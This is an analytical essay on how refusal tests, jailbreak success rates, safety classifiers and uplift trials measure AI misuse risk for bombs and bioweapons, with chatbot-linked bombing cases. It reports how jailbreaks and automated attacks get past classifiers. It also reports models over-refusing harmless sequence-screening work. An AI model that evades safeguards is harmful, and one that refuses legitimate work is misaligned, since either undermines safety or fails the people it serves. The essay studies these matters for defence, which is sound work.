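Suppose a developer sends its model 1,000 independent requests for help with a bomb and the model refuses them all. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.3% per request, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make zero failures less likely, so 0.3% is the upper 95% confidence bound. As a rule of thumb, when there are no failures, this bound is 3 divided by the number of requests.

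An attacker can try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If p is 0.3%, someone who tries 500 times has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate could be far lower, but the developer cannot rule out 0.3% with only 1,000 requests. To show with 95% confidence that someone who tries 500 times has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, the developer would need about 29,000 requests without a single failure. An objective of 98 refusals in 100 is very weak by comparison, because at a failure rate of 2%, someone who tries 35 times has a slightly better than even chance.

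Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of repetition directly. They sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, once each, and none of their graders found a harmful answer. Then they sent each request 100 times at the software's default settings. The AI grader found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, while one of the researchers, who read the answers informally, put the share at 42%. A failure rate of 0.7% per try would fit both results, since a model with that rate would refuse all 50 single requests about 70% of the time.

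Attempts are not always independent, and sometimes this helps the defender. If a model always answers three questions in a thousand and always refuses the rest, its failure rate is 0.3%. But someone who needs the answer to a refused question gains nothing by repeating it, so the 78% figure does not apply to them.

Deliberate attackers can push the failure rate above the 0.3% bound, which holds for requests drawn at random from the same pool as the developer's test requests. An attacker picks wording he thinks will work, changes it after each refusal, and can copy published methods. So the average failure rate over the testers' methods matters much less than the failure rate under the best method anyone has found. Most of the 37 jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues tried produced poor answers, but when they took the best jailbreak for each request, the average score on three models was between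 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1.

A published jailbreak also raises every attacker's chance of success at once. Sending more random requests before release does little to reveal this risk. However, the developer can block a published jailbreak after learning of it and close the accounts of people who keep asking, which makes 500 tries much harder to make than the formula implies.

### Classifiers and their two kinds of error

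Companies have also added classifiers as a safeguard. These are separate AI systems that read a conversation and block it if it seems to concern weapons. A classifier can miss a dangerous request or block a harmless one, and its designers can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other. An attack success rate measures only the missed requests, so a classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

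Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules about weapons. Anthropic reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests and increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. In a public contest with cash rewards, participants found one jailbreak that worked on many different questions.

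*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version. A first check, which uses the model's own internal activity and takes very little compute, runs on every conversation. It passes about 5.5% of them to a second classifier, which takes more compute and reads the answer together with the question. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

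That figure includes correct flags, so the system wrongly flagged at most that share of all queries. But most chatbot users never ask about anything close to a weapon. If 1% of queries concerned chemistry or biology (an invented figure) and all the flagged queries were among them, the system would flag 5% of the queries in those subjects.

To measure missed requests, Cunningham and colleagues rely on people who tried to break the system. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, meaning a method that got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would. Nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight to that standard. The rate of one success in 198,000 attempts measures how often testers discovered such a method, not how often the method works. The tester who found it needed only 30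 hours, and anyone who has it can reuse it.

The result also depends heavily on who is trying to break the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside their reward programme found jailbreaks that worked on many questions against the previous version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. A few months later, Zhu and colleagues ran an automated attack on the classifier then in use and got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past it, depending on the model. The same attack reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2%.

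Wrongful refusals can be very common in specialist work. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards and counted how often each model refused.

| Model | Refused, toxin sequences | Refused, harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Haiku 4.5 never refused to engage, but it let every toxin sequence through. It rejected only one sequence, a harmless one, on the ground that it contained invalid codes. Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the toxins than Opus 4.8 did, but almost six times as many of the harmless sequences. Sonnet 5 would rank first on the toxin figures alone, but a working biologist would probably choose Opus 4.8.

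Anthropic faced the same trade-off with Claude Fable 5, which it launched with deliberately broad biology classifiers. Requests they flag go to another model. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* describes an August 2026 revision that cut these transfers by about 85% in testing, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the other model. Anthropic also tested whether the revised system still caught harmful content, but the article gives no figure for this.

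### The nuclear classifier

The classifier most closely related to bombs comes from Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the NNSA spent a year testing Claude and drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. The agency had to keep some of its knowledge secret and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so they validated the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 according to the news site FedScoop.

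Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons queries, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all queries correctly. If the test contained only these two kinds of query, these figures imply that about 73% of the queries concerned weapons. That would leave only around 80 harmless queries, so the true rate of wrongful flags could be nearly 4% even though the test found none.

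Almost all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless, so even a small rate of wrongful flags would matter. If one conversation in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would flag more than 100 students, engineers and novelists for every dangerous user it caught. The classifier also missed 5.2% of weapons queries. If misses are independent, a person who sent 13 different queries would have about an even chance of getting at least one past it, though the model behind the classifier might still refuse to answer. Anthropic says that the classifier seems to work well on real conversations, but Anthropic doesn't give error rates for them.

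### From evasion time to expected harm

All these figures measure what happens to requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could use such tests to estimate expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. The paper's hypothetical developer has a model that could help novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The developer argues that the model's safeguards keep the added risk below a chosen threshold.

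One method measures time instead of the attack success rate. Experts write a set of requests that represents the help a novice would need. A red team, people the developer pays to defeat its safeguards, then tries to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each member has fulfilled after each hour. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Jailbreaks that make answers worse also lower the score, so the developer doesn't need a separate assumption about that effect.

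Constant bans would disrupt the test, so the red team keeps its accounts, and the developer adds a time penalty each time it would have banned one. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account under a false identity. The developer combines the results into a curve showing how much time someone must spend on evasion to get a given number of answers.

The next step is to ask how many people would persist for that long. Experts estimate how much time would-be attackers are willing to invest, and how the chance of success grows with the time spent, both without AI and with the unprotected model. The safeguards stretch the second of these curves. In symbols,

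p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with safeguards, r is the number of requests, Q is how many requests a novice would get through per day if nothing stood in the way, and E(r) is the time spent on evasion. A novice reaches the same chance of success as before, but later, and some people will have given up by then.

Averaging over everyone's patience gives an overall chance of success. The yearly risk is this chance multiplied by the number of attempts and by the damage per success, which is the expected-harm formula again. The model's contribution is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no AI. (The printed formula for the risk with no AI contains the success curve for the unprotected model, which appears to be a slip, because with it the safeguarded model could never add any risk.)

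The table below applies the method to invented figures, with 100 attempts a year and two deaths per successful attempt. Each month of useful help requires two months of evading the safeguards, so someone with three months gets one month of help.

| Time the person will spend | Share of attempts | Chance without AI | Chance with the unprotected model | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
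| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 12 months | 10% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Average over all attempts | | 0.9% | 5.4% | 1.6% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 1.8 | 10.8 | 3.2 |

The model would add 9.0 expected deaths a year without safeguards and adds 1.4 with them. The safeguards make the 50 least patient people give up before they get any useful help from the model.

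The example also shows why the shape of the evasion curve matters. Suppose attackers needed one month to find a jailbreak and could then use it indefinitely. The person with three months would get two months of help, and the person with a year would get eleven. If their chances of success were then 4% and 19%, the model would add 5.2 deaths a year. If somebody published the jailbreak and the developer did nothing, the figure would go back up to 9.0. The model could have an attack success rate of 1% under any of these three outcomes.

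The developer measures only two of the inputs, the evasion curve and the time attackers lose to bans, and experts still have to adjust the second for illegal methods that a red team can't use. Tests of the model's capabilities inform the estimates of Q and of success with the unprotected model. Experts estimate the number of attempts, attackers' patience, the chance of success without AI and the damage per success.

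### Objections to the safeguards case

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, and that the developer can choose pessimistic values when unsure. They acknowledge that a developer that is pessimistic about everything will raise false alarms and restrict models that are safe enough. The calculation is probably most useful for comparing safeguards, because the number of attempts and the damage per success affect every option equally.

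The model also holds the number of attempts fixed, so it leaves out people who would never have started without a chatbot. In the invented bomb example at the beginning, extra attempts accounted for more than a third of the added deaths from small bombs. The researchers admit that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make each one conservative, in this case by entering a higher number of attempts. A developer could do that, but refusal tests can't be used to work out how much higher the number should be.

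A related assumption is that a novice keeps putting the same requests to the model, however long it takes to evade the safeguards. With very strong safeguards, his estimated chance of success would be lower than it was without AI, and the model would seem to save lives. In reality he would go back to his search engine, so the developer should never let the estimate fall below his chance without AI.

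A red team of a few dozen people may miss jailbreaks that millions of users find, so Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release. Their proposal includes rewards for anyone who reports a jailbreak and a budget for buying jailbreaks on black markets. If the estimated risk is heading for the threshold, the developer would have a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because the attackers' projects were slow.

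The argument also requires the safeguards to stay on. Clymer and colleagues cite as evidence the developer's own commitments and the lack of outsiders both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. But safeguards may be off without an outsider removing them. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and the gap doesn't show that anyone misused the model. But a red team that tested the public service would have measured safeguards that this traffic didn't have. A year earlier, a critic on the AI Lab Watch blog had written in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that some companies' safeguards seemed adequate if enabled, but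 that it was unclear whether they were always enabled.

The same critic pointed out that anyone who stole the model's weights could easily disable all of these safeguards. The safety case covers only use through the developer's own service, so the developer would need a separate argument about theft.

The most damaging limitation for the bomb claim, which Clymer and colleagues state themselves, is that their argument is hard to justify where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. The argument suits a project such as making a pathogen, where a novice might need months of help and the developer has time to react. Somebody building a small explosive device may need only a few answers, so he would have to get past the safeguards only a few times and could finish before the developer's month to react was up.

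## Bombings in which the attacker used a chatbot

Since January 2025, investigators in the United States and India have described several bombings in which the attacker or an associate had asked a chatbot about explosives. These cases are direct evidence that people use models this way, but most of the evidence that could show whether a model added to the harm is not public.

### Las Vegas

On 1 January 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck packed with fireworks exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Matthew Livelsberger, the US Army soldier who had packed the truck, shot himself inside it moments before the explosion. Fortune (2025) reported that the blast caused minor injuries to seven people and virtually no damage to the hotel. Six days later, police announced that Livelsberger had used OpenAI's ChatGPT to help plan the attack. MPR News (2025) reported that Sheriff Kevin McMahill called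 it the first incident he knew of on US soil in which somebody had used ChatGPT to help build a device.

Police said that Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition, and where he could legally buy fireworks. He asked a series of these questions the day before he rented the truck, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025). TRT World's *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast* reported that officials did not disclose the answers. OpenAI said in response that its tools provide publicly available information and warn against harmful or illegal activities, according to The Media Line's *Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Linked to Suspect's Use of ChatGPT*.

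OpenAI's reply is in effect an argument about the baseline, meaning what Livelsberger could have done without ChatGPT. If the same information was on the open web, he could have found it there, though ChatGPT probably saved him some time. His background suggests he probably would have found it. Fortune reported that he was a Green Beret, a member of the Army's special forces, and had deployed twice to Afghanistan.

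It is harder to say whether he would have done as much harm, because accounts of his aims differ. McMahill thought the attacker had planned to do more damage and that the truck's steel sides had absorbed much of the force. But according to officials in a report carried by Police1, the attacker wrote that he did not intend to kill anyone else.

### Palm Springs

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. The only evidence that he used a chatbot is one sentence in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, which summarizes an FBI affidavit. It states that records from an AI chat application show Bartkus researching how to make powerful explosions. The department didn't describe the chatbot's answers or name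 the application or its developer, so no company has had to respond.

Bartkus did this research in January, almost four months before the attack. Three days after the research, Daniel Park, an online acquaintance who shared his belief that people should not be born, arrived for a two-week stay. Prosecutors allege that the two men ran experiments in Bartkus's garage. They also allege that Park supplied about 270 pounds of a chemical used to make explosives, two thirds of it shortly before the visit and the rest in the days before the bombing.

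Law enforcement sources told the Los Angeles Times that Bartkus was also skilled in assembling explosive devices and had built rockets for a long time (*Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb*, 2025). Park allegedly had written instructions for an explosive similar to the one used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. With that experience, a supplier and a second set of instructions, Bartkus could probably have built a bomb without the chatbot. The chatbot may still have helped him correct a mistake or make the bomb stronger, but only his conversations with it could show whether it did. Park died in custody, according to KIRO 7, so he will not face a trial where those conversations could become public.

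### Later cases

A car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi on 10 November 2025 killed the bomber, a doctor named Umar un Nabi, and 11 others, and injured 29 people (The Week, 2026). India's National Investigation Agency has charged ten people. It alleges that one of them, Jasir Bilal Wani, used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about explosive devices and rockets, and followed the advice throughout his experiments (The Week, *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?*, 2026).

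India TV (2026) reported that investigators also allege the group tested a rocket device in a forest in Kashmir. If ChatGPT helped only with the rockets, it contributed nothing to the deaths in Delhi. The group also seems to have come together without a chatbot, since Deccan Chronicle's *Red Fort Blast* reports that Nabi had been rebuilding it since early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. In terms of the expected-harm formula, the attempt would probably have gone ahead anyway, and the open questions are whether ChatGPT changed its chance of success or the size of the bomb.

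The U.S. Department of Justice accuses Michael Gann of building at least seven explosive devices in 2025, storing most of them on Manhattan rooftops and throwing at least one onto subway tracks. None of the devices injured anyone, according to Associated Press' *Man built and stashed homemade bombs throughout New York City, prosecutors say* (2025). Court documents cited in NBC News' *Helped by AI, man built bombs he planned to detonate in Manhattan* (2025) allege that he built them with the help of AI and called the process "easier than buying gun powder". If he expected it to be that easy before he began, the chatbot may have influenced his decision to try. But Court Watch's *#130* reports that he also told the FBI he had learned from online videos.

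### Which evidence could settle the counterfactual

With a complete chat log and the dates of purchases and experiments, an investigator could check whether the chatbot's answers were correct, whether the attacker acted on them, and whether he had already read the same information elsewhere. In the Palm Springs case, for instance, the log might show that the chatbot explained why an experiment had failed, or that it refused to answer and the attacker then searched the web.

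Authorities can obtain chatbot logs. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after his office reviewed the conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Thubron, *OpenAI faces criminal investigation after murder suspect asked ChatGPT*). For the bombings, the public has mostly seen summaries of the attackers' questions. The skills the attackers already had are better documented, at least for Livelsberger and Bartkus, but little is public about their other searches.

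Even with a full chat log, investigators could not be certain what the attacker would have done without the chatbot. The strongest evidence that the chatbot had a large effect would be that an attacker with no relevant experience failed repeatedly using other sources, then succeeded after a specific answer from the chatbot. No public account of these bombings describes this happening.

### What a collection of cases adds

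Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova, researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, gathered cases more systematically in *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026). They count at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. Many more cases will probably follow, but a rising number would not by itself show that AI causes attacks. If 40% of adults used chatbots (an invented figure) and chatbots had no effect on bombing, about 40% of bombers would use them too. Police are also more likely to search for chat records now than before the Las Vegas explosion.

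Some of the most detailed evidence that AI helps attackers comes from Nigeria. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, who said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023. Its uses included making bombs more lethal and studying failed attacks. "Trial and error can kill you," said a former commander, who valued AI for its accuracy. Better advice could increase the number of attempted bombings as well as their success rate, because bomb-makers who survive can make more bombs.

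These are former fighters' own estimates of how much a tool helped them, and the group had been making bombs for years before it had chatbots. Juelich's interviews are good evidence that experienced attackers find the models useful, which matters because developers' thresholds often concern novices. The interviews don't provide an uplift ratio, which would require a comparison with similar units that worked without AI.

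The cases also leave out most would-be attackers who gave up after a chatbot refused to help, or whose bombs failed because a chatbot misled them, since these people rarely come to anyone's attention. Researchers who study only the plots that police discovered therefore miss harm that the safeguards prevented. They also miss chatbot use by successful attackers whose phones and computers nobody searched. These omissions bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

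### Whether national counts could reveal an increase

National statistics avoid part of this problem, because they include bombings whether or not anyone checked if the attacker used a chatbot. The US Bomb Data Center, part of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), counts an explosion as a bombing if someone criminally used an explosive or a device with intent to cause damage or harm. ATF's *2025 Explosives Incident Report* gives 254 bombings for 2025. Improvised explosive devices accounted for 92 of them, and 131 fell into a category that includes fireworks, commercial and military explosives, and homemade mixtures.

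Suppose, using invented figures, that there would be 300 bombings a year without chatbots and that chatbots raise this by 10%, to 330. If bombings happen independently and at a steady rate, the yearly count without chatbots would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √300, or about 17. An analyst who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would need to see about 329 bombings in a year to conclude that the rate had risen. With chatbots, the average is 330, so the count would reach 329 only about half the time.

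The result depends heavily on what the analyst knows about the baseline and how much real counts vary:

| Assumption | Chance of detecting a 10% rise |
|---|---|
| The baseline is exactly 300, and the analyst has one year of data | 53% |
| The baseline is exactly 300, and the analyst has three years of data | 90% |
| The analyst can only compare one year with the year before | 34% |
| The baseline is exactly 300, but yearly counts have a standard deviation of 50 | 15% |

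The last row is probably the most realistic. ATF's *2024 Explosives Incident Report* gives 353 bombings for 2024, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *How Many Bombings Your State Had Last Year* (2022) cites ATF's figure of 381 for 2021. Recorded bombings fell by 99 between 2024 and 2025, about four times the standard deviation expected from chance alone for the difference between two such years. Either the underlying rate of bombings changed or agencies recorded them differently.

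There are good reasons to suspect the way incidents are recorded, since state and local agencies report voluntarily and fewer people seem to be using the system. ATF's *2019 Explosives Incident Report* lists 12,515 registered users, its *2022 Explosives Incident Report* lists 7,965 active users, and its *2024 Arson Incident Report* lists just over 5,900 registered users. For 2025, ATF gives reduced open-source reporting and changed procedures as possible reasons for the lower total of explosives-related incidents. It also classified 221 explosions as undetermined, almost as many as it classified as bombings.

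ATF's 2025 report gives the fall in bombings as 15%, but the fall between the two printed counts is 28%. Someone may have copied the percentage for all explosions, which did fall by 15%, or ATF may have revised its 2024 count. The report also lists no suspects killed by explosions in 2025, although Bartkus died in his own blast. Either he is counted among the victims or the database omits his death.

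An analyst could look only at homemade explosives, where a chatbot's instructions would matter most. ATF's main reporting system recorded 14 explosions with a homemade main charge in 2025 and an average of about 17 a year since 2021. With a baseline of 17, the rate would have to rise by nearly half for a one-year test to have an even chance of detecting the increase. Chance variation is proportionally larger in small counts, so narrowing the category makes the test less sensitive unless the effect is much more concentrated there.

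ATF's count fell, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 74 extremist attacks and disrupted plots in the United States in 2025, up 27% on 2024, according to a summary by WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities. Firearms featured in 69% of those incidents, so the rise is weak evidence of any change in bombings. The fall in ATF's count doesn't show that chatbots are harmless either, because it might have fallen further without them.

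National counts are no help in tracking the risk of very large attacks. As in the hypothetical example of large bombs, the risk could triple and most decades would still pass without such an attack.

### What developers know

AI companies hold records that neither police nor ATF has, including refused requests and the user accounts of people who never built anything. OpenAI, Anthropic and others publish reports on misuse they have detected. If these reports stated how many different people seriously sought help with explosives, how many the model refused and how many persisted, they would provide some of the missing evidence about attempts.

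A company would have trouble producing that number because one person can open several accounts, and a novelist can ask the same question as a bomber. The count would also rise whenever the company improved its detection, much as ATF's count may fall when agencies stop reporting. The company also cannot see whether a refused user gives up or opens a competitor's chatbot.

Legal duties to report serious incidents could reveal cases that a company would rather not publish, but the company first has to learn that an incident has happened. In Las Vegas and Palm Springs, law enforcement disclosed the chatbot's role after the explosions. A developer's own logs would contain the attacker's questions but no record of the bombing. For a reporting duty to capture such cases reliably, investigators would have to tell the developer which account belonged to the attacker, and the developer would have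 to disclose the chatbot's answers as well as the fact that it was used. A regulator would then have a list of attacks in which a model played some part, but would still need to estimate how many would have happened without it.

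## Anthropic's numerical uplift threshold for biological weapons

Before releasing a model, a developer can make the comparison missing from the bombing cases by asking volunteers with and without the model to plan an attack. Anthropic has run trials like this for biological weapons, and in 2025 it published how large an improvement it would consider dangerous. Few companies had done as much. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight companies' tests and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not attached a clear risk threshold to any of their biological tests.

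### Two limits and a trial

Anthropic's policy at the time required protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. These protections make a model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports the tests Anthropic ran before releasing them and gives numbers for this capability threshold. According to Anthropic's threat analysis, a "total uplift" of 5× or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable.

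To measure the uplift, Anthropic hired outside participants in groups of 8 to 10 and gave them up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude, with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
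|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Because the safeguards were off, the trial shows what the models could do for someone who had defeated them or stolen the weights. That is the right test for deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, but it doesn't measure the risk from the publicly available service.

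Both ratios were below 2.8×. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with its existing, lighter safeguards (ASL-2). It judged Opus 4's result too close to that limit to rule out the higher risk level, so it added the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

Biosecurity specialists also questioned Opus 4 for three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. On one of two long virology tasks, the model's best score in five attempts was 83%, above the 80% threshold that Anthropic treated as a sign of ASL-3 capability. But Opus 4 beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic had set the threshold at 27.

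### Why no model could reach 5×

The published ratios appear to be one average score divided by another, since 63% divided by 25% is 2.52, and rounding could explain the small difference from the published figure. If scores cannot exceed 100%, a model that led every participant to a perfect plan would have an uplift of 4× over the 25% baseline. Ho and Berg asked whether a 5× uplift would therefore require a score of 125%, but acknowledged that the scale might not stop at 100%, since Anthropic did not state its range.

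Anthropic gave an alternative form of the upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but defined neither "raw" nor "total" uplift where it set the limits. The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) left the wording unchanged. Ho and Berg guess at this formula:

raw uplift = (score with the model − control score) / score with the model

The guess fits well, because a fivefold ratio gives 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. But the two limits would then be equivalent. With controls at 25%, raw uplift can't exceed 0.75, whether it is defined this way or as the difference between the two scores.

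The limit would be reachable under a third formula, which defines raw uplift as the share of the possible improvement that participants achieved. For Opus 4, that share is (63 − 25) / (100 − 25), or about 0.51. A model would reach 0.8 at an average score of 85%. However, there is no sign that Anthropic meant this formula.

The lower limit of 2.8× could be reached with an average score of 70%. But the required score also depends on how well the control group does, as the table shows for a scale with a maximum of 100%.

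| Control group's average | Score needed for 2.8× | Score needed for 5× | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 50% | 10× |
| 20% | 56% | 100% | 5× |
| 25% | 70% | 125% | 4× |
| 36% | 101% | 180% | 2.78× |

If the controls had averaged 36%, any model would have passed, even one that wrote flawless plans. A company could raise the average to that level by recruiting more skilled volunteers or by waiting for search engines to improve. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did either, but a limit on a ratio needs a rule about who the controls are and what they may use.

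Anthropic did fix part of the baseline by measuring success relative to what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. A fixed date prevents a series of small increases from going unnoticed. If each new model were 1.5 times as helpful as the last, none would come near 2.8× when compared with its predecessor, but the third would be about 3.4 times as helpful as the starting point. The drawback is that the trial doesn't measure marginal risk relative to other AI models already on the market. Ho and Berg point out that nobody knew how OpenAI's o4-mini, a model of broadly similar ability, would have done in the same trial.

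### How precise the 2.53× figure is

Anthropic doesn't explain what the ± figures mean. They could be standard deviations, which describe how much individual participants differed. With nine people in a group, a standard deviation of 13 points gives the average a standard error of 13/√9, or 4.3 points. That is 17% of the control group's average and 7% of the Opus 4 group's. The uncertainty in the ratio, on a logarithmic scale, is then about

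√(0.17² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.19

Dividing and multiplying 2.53 by e^(1.96 × 0.19) gives a 95% interval of about 1.75× to 3.6×. The other possible meanings of ± give wider intervals.

| Meaning of ± (nine people per group) | Interval for Opus 4 | Interval for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.75× to 3.6× | 1.2× to 2.5× |
| 95% margin of error | 1.4× to 4.4× | 0.9× to 3.0× |
| Standard error | 0.8× to 7.6× | 0.5× to 5.3× |

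The interval for Opus 4 includes 2.8× on every reading. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because a difference of a few points is proportionally much larger for its 25% average than for the Opus 4 group's 63%. If the controls had averaged 22%, the same Opus 4 scores would have given a ratio of 2.86×, above the limit. Anthropic would have needed nearly 120 people in each group to show with 95% confidence that the true ratio, measured at 2.53×, was below 2.8×, assuming the same averages and spread.

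So Anthropic was right not to take 2.53× at face value. It would have made the same two decisions by treating a model as safe enough only if the top of the interval was below 2.8×. If the ± figures are standard deviations, Sonnet 4 passes this test and Opus 4 doesn't. However, the trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released.

The interval doesn't cover errors in the grading, which can be just as large. Anthropic reported two trials in the system card for the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic's employees averaged 27% and 57%, a ratio of about 2.1× in both trials. Deloitte then updated its rubric, and the figure for the same model fell to 1.53×.

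A numerical limit on a test score means little unless the developer also keeps the grading the same. Anthropic kept the limits of 2.8× and 5× after the rubric changed. Under the old rubric, Opus 4's ratio would have been about 3.5× if it had risen in the same proportion.

Averages also don't show how well the most successful participants did. One Anthropic employee in the earlier trials scored 91%, compared with an average of 57% for employees with the model, though even the best plan contained critical mistakes.

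### From a written plan to a weapon

The 3.7 Sonnet card helps explain how Anthropic ended up with a limit that no model could reach. It describes 5× and 2.8× as limits for a "real-world" uplift trial. If such a trial measured how many people succeed at the whole task, the control group's success rate would probably be very low, and a fivefold uplift, such as a rise from 1% to 5%, would be possible. Anthropic then applied similar limits to scores on written plans, where the control group already earned a quarter of the marks.

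Before seeing the results of the 3.7 Sonnet trials, Anthropic also set a limit on the score itself. An average of 80% in the group with the model would indicate ASL-3 capability, and an average below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. With controls at 25%, a score of 80% is a ratio of 3.2×, so the same model could be classified differently under the two sets of limits. The limit on the score is easier to defend in one respect, because a high score in the control group can't make it unreachable.

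Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are "substantially weaker proxies" for real scenarios, because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It used a similar limit anyway, to be conservative. The limit is conservative if the missing obstacles stop people no matter how good their advice is, since the real uplift would then be smaller than the uplift measured in the trials.

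But the real uplift could also be larger. Suppose, as an invented example, that a weapon requires ten steps, that every step has to work, and that the rubric gives equal marks for each. If participants get each step right 25% of the time without the model and 63% of the time with it, and the steps are independent, their chance of getting all ten right rises from about one in a million to about one in a hundred. The ratio of scores is 2.5, but the ratio of success rates is about 10,000. In the actual trial, every plan in every group had critical failures, so the success rate was zero both with and without the model, and the ratio of success rates is undefined.

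Anthropic stated in both system cards that it was not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. The biological risk sections don't give that model's structure, inputs or results. This is the most important gap in the derivation, because only such a model could justify 2.8× over, say, 2× or 4×.

An uplift ratio limits the added harm only if the baseline is known. If nothing else changed, a 2.8× uplift in the chance of success would add 18 expected deaths a year to a baseline of 10, but 1,800 to a baseline of 1,000. Anthropic must have had some baseline in mind when it called 2.8× acceptable, but outsiders can't check it. The NRC, by contrast, published each step between its limit on large releases and its limit on deaths.

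Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) also describes a 2024 laboratory pilot study in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and the others with only the internet. Claude produced no visible uplift, but everyone in both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many experts believe.

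A study of eight people doing easy tasks can't settle that. When the controls nearly always succeed, a model can barely improve the results, and the same ceiling limits the ratio of scores. Anthropic later co-sponsored a much larger laboratory study. It also disclosed that its staff disagreed about the size of the biological risk and whether anyone could estimate it meaningfully.

### A virology threshold that models had already passed

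The same system card has a much easier threshold to interpret, based on the Virology Capabilities Test. This test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, measures how well models solve practical virology problems, often with images. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and Anthropic considered the threshold reached if a model scored at least that high. Any evaluator with the test and the model could check whether it did.

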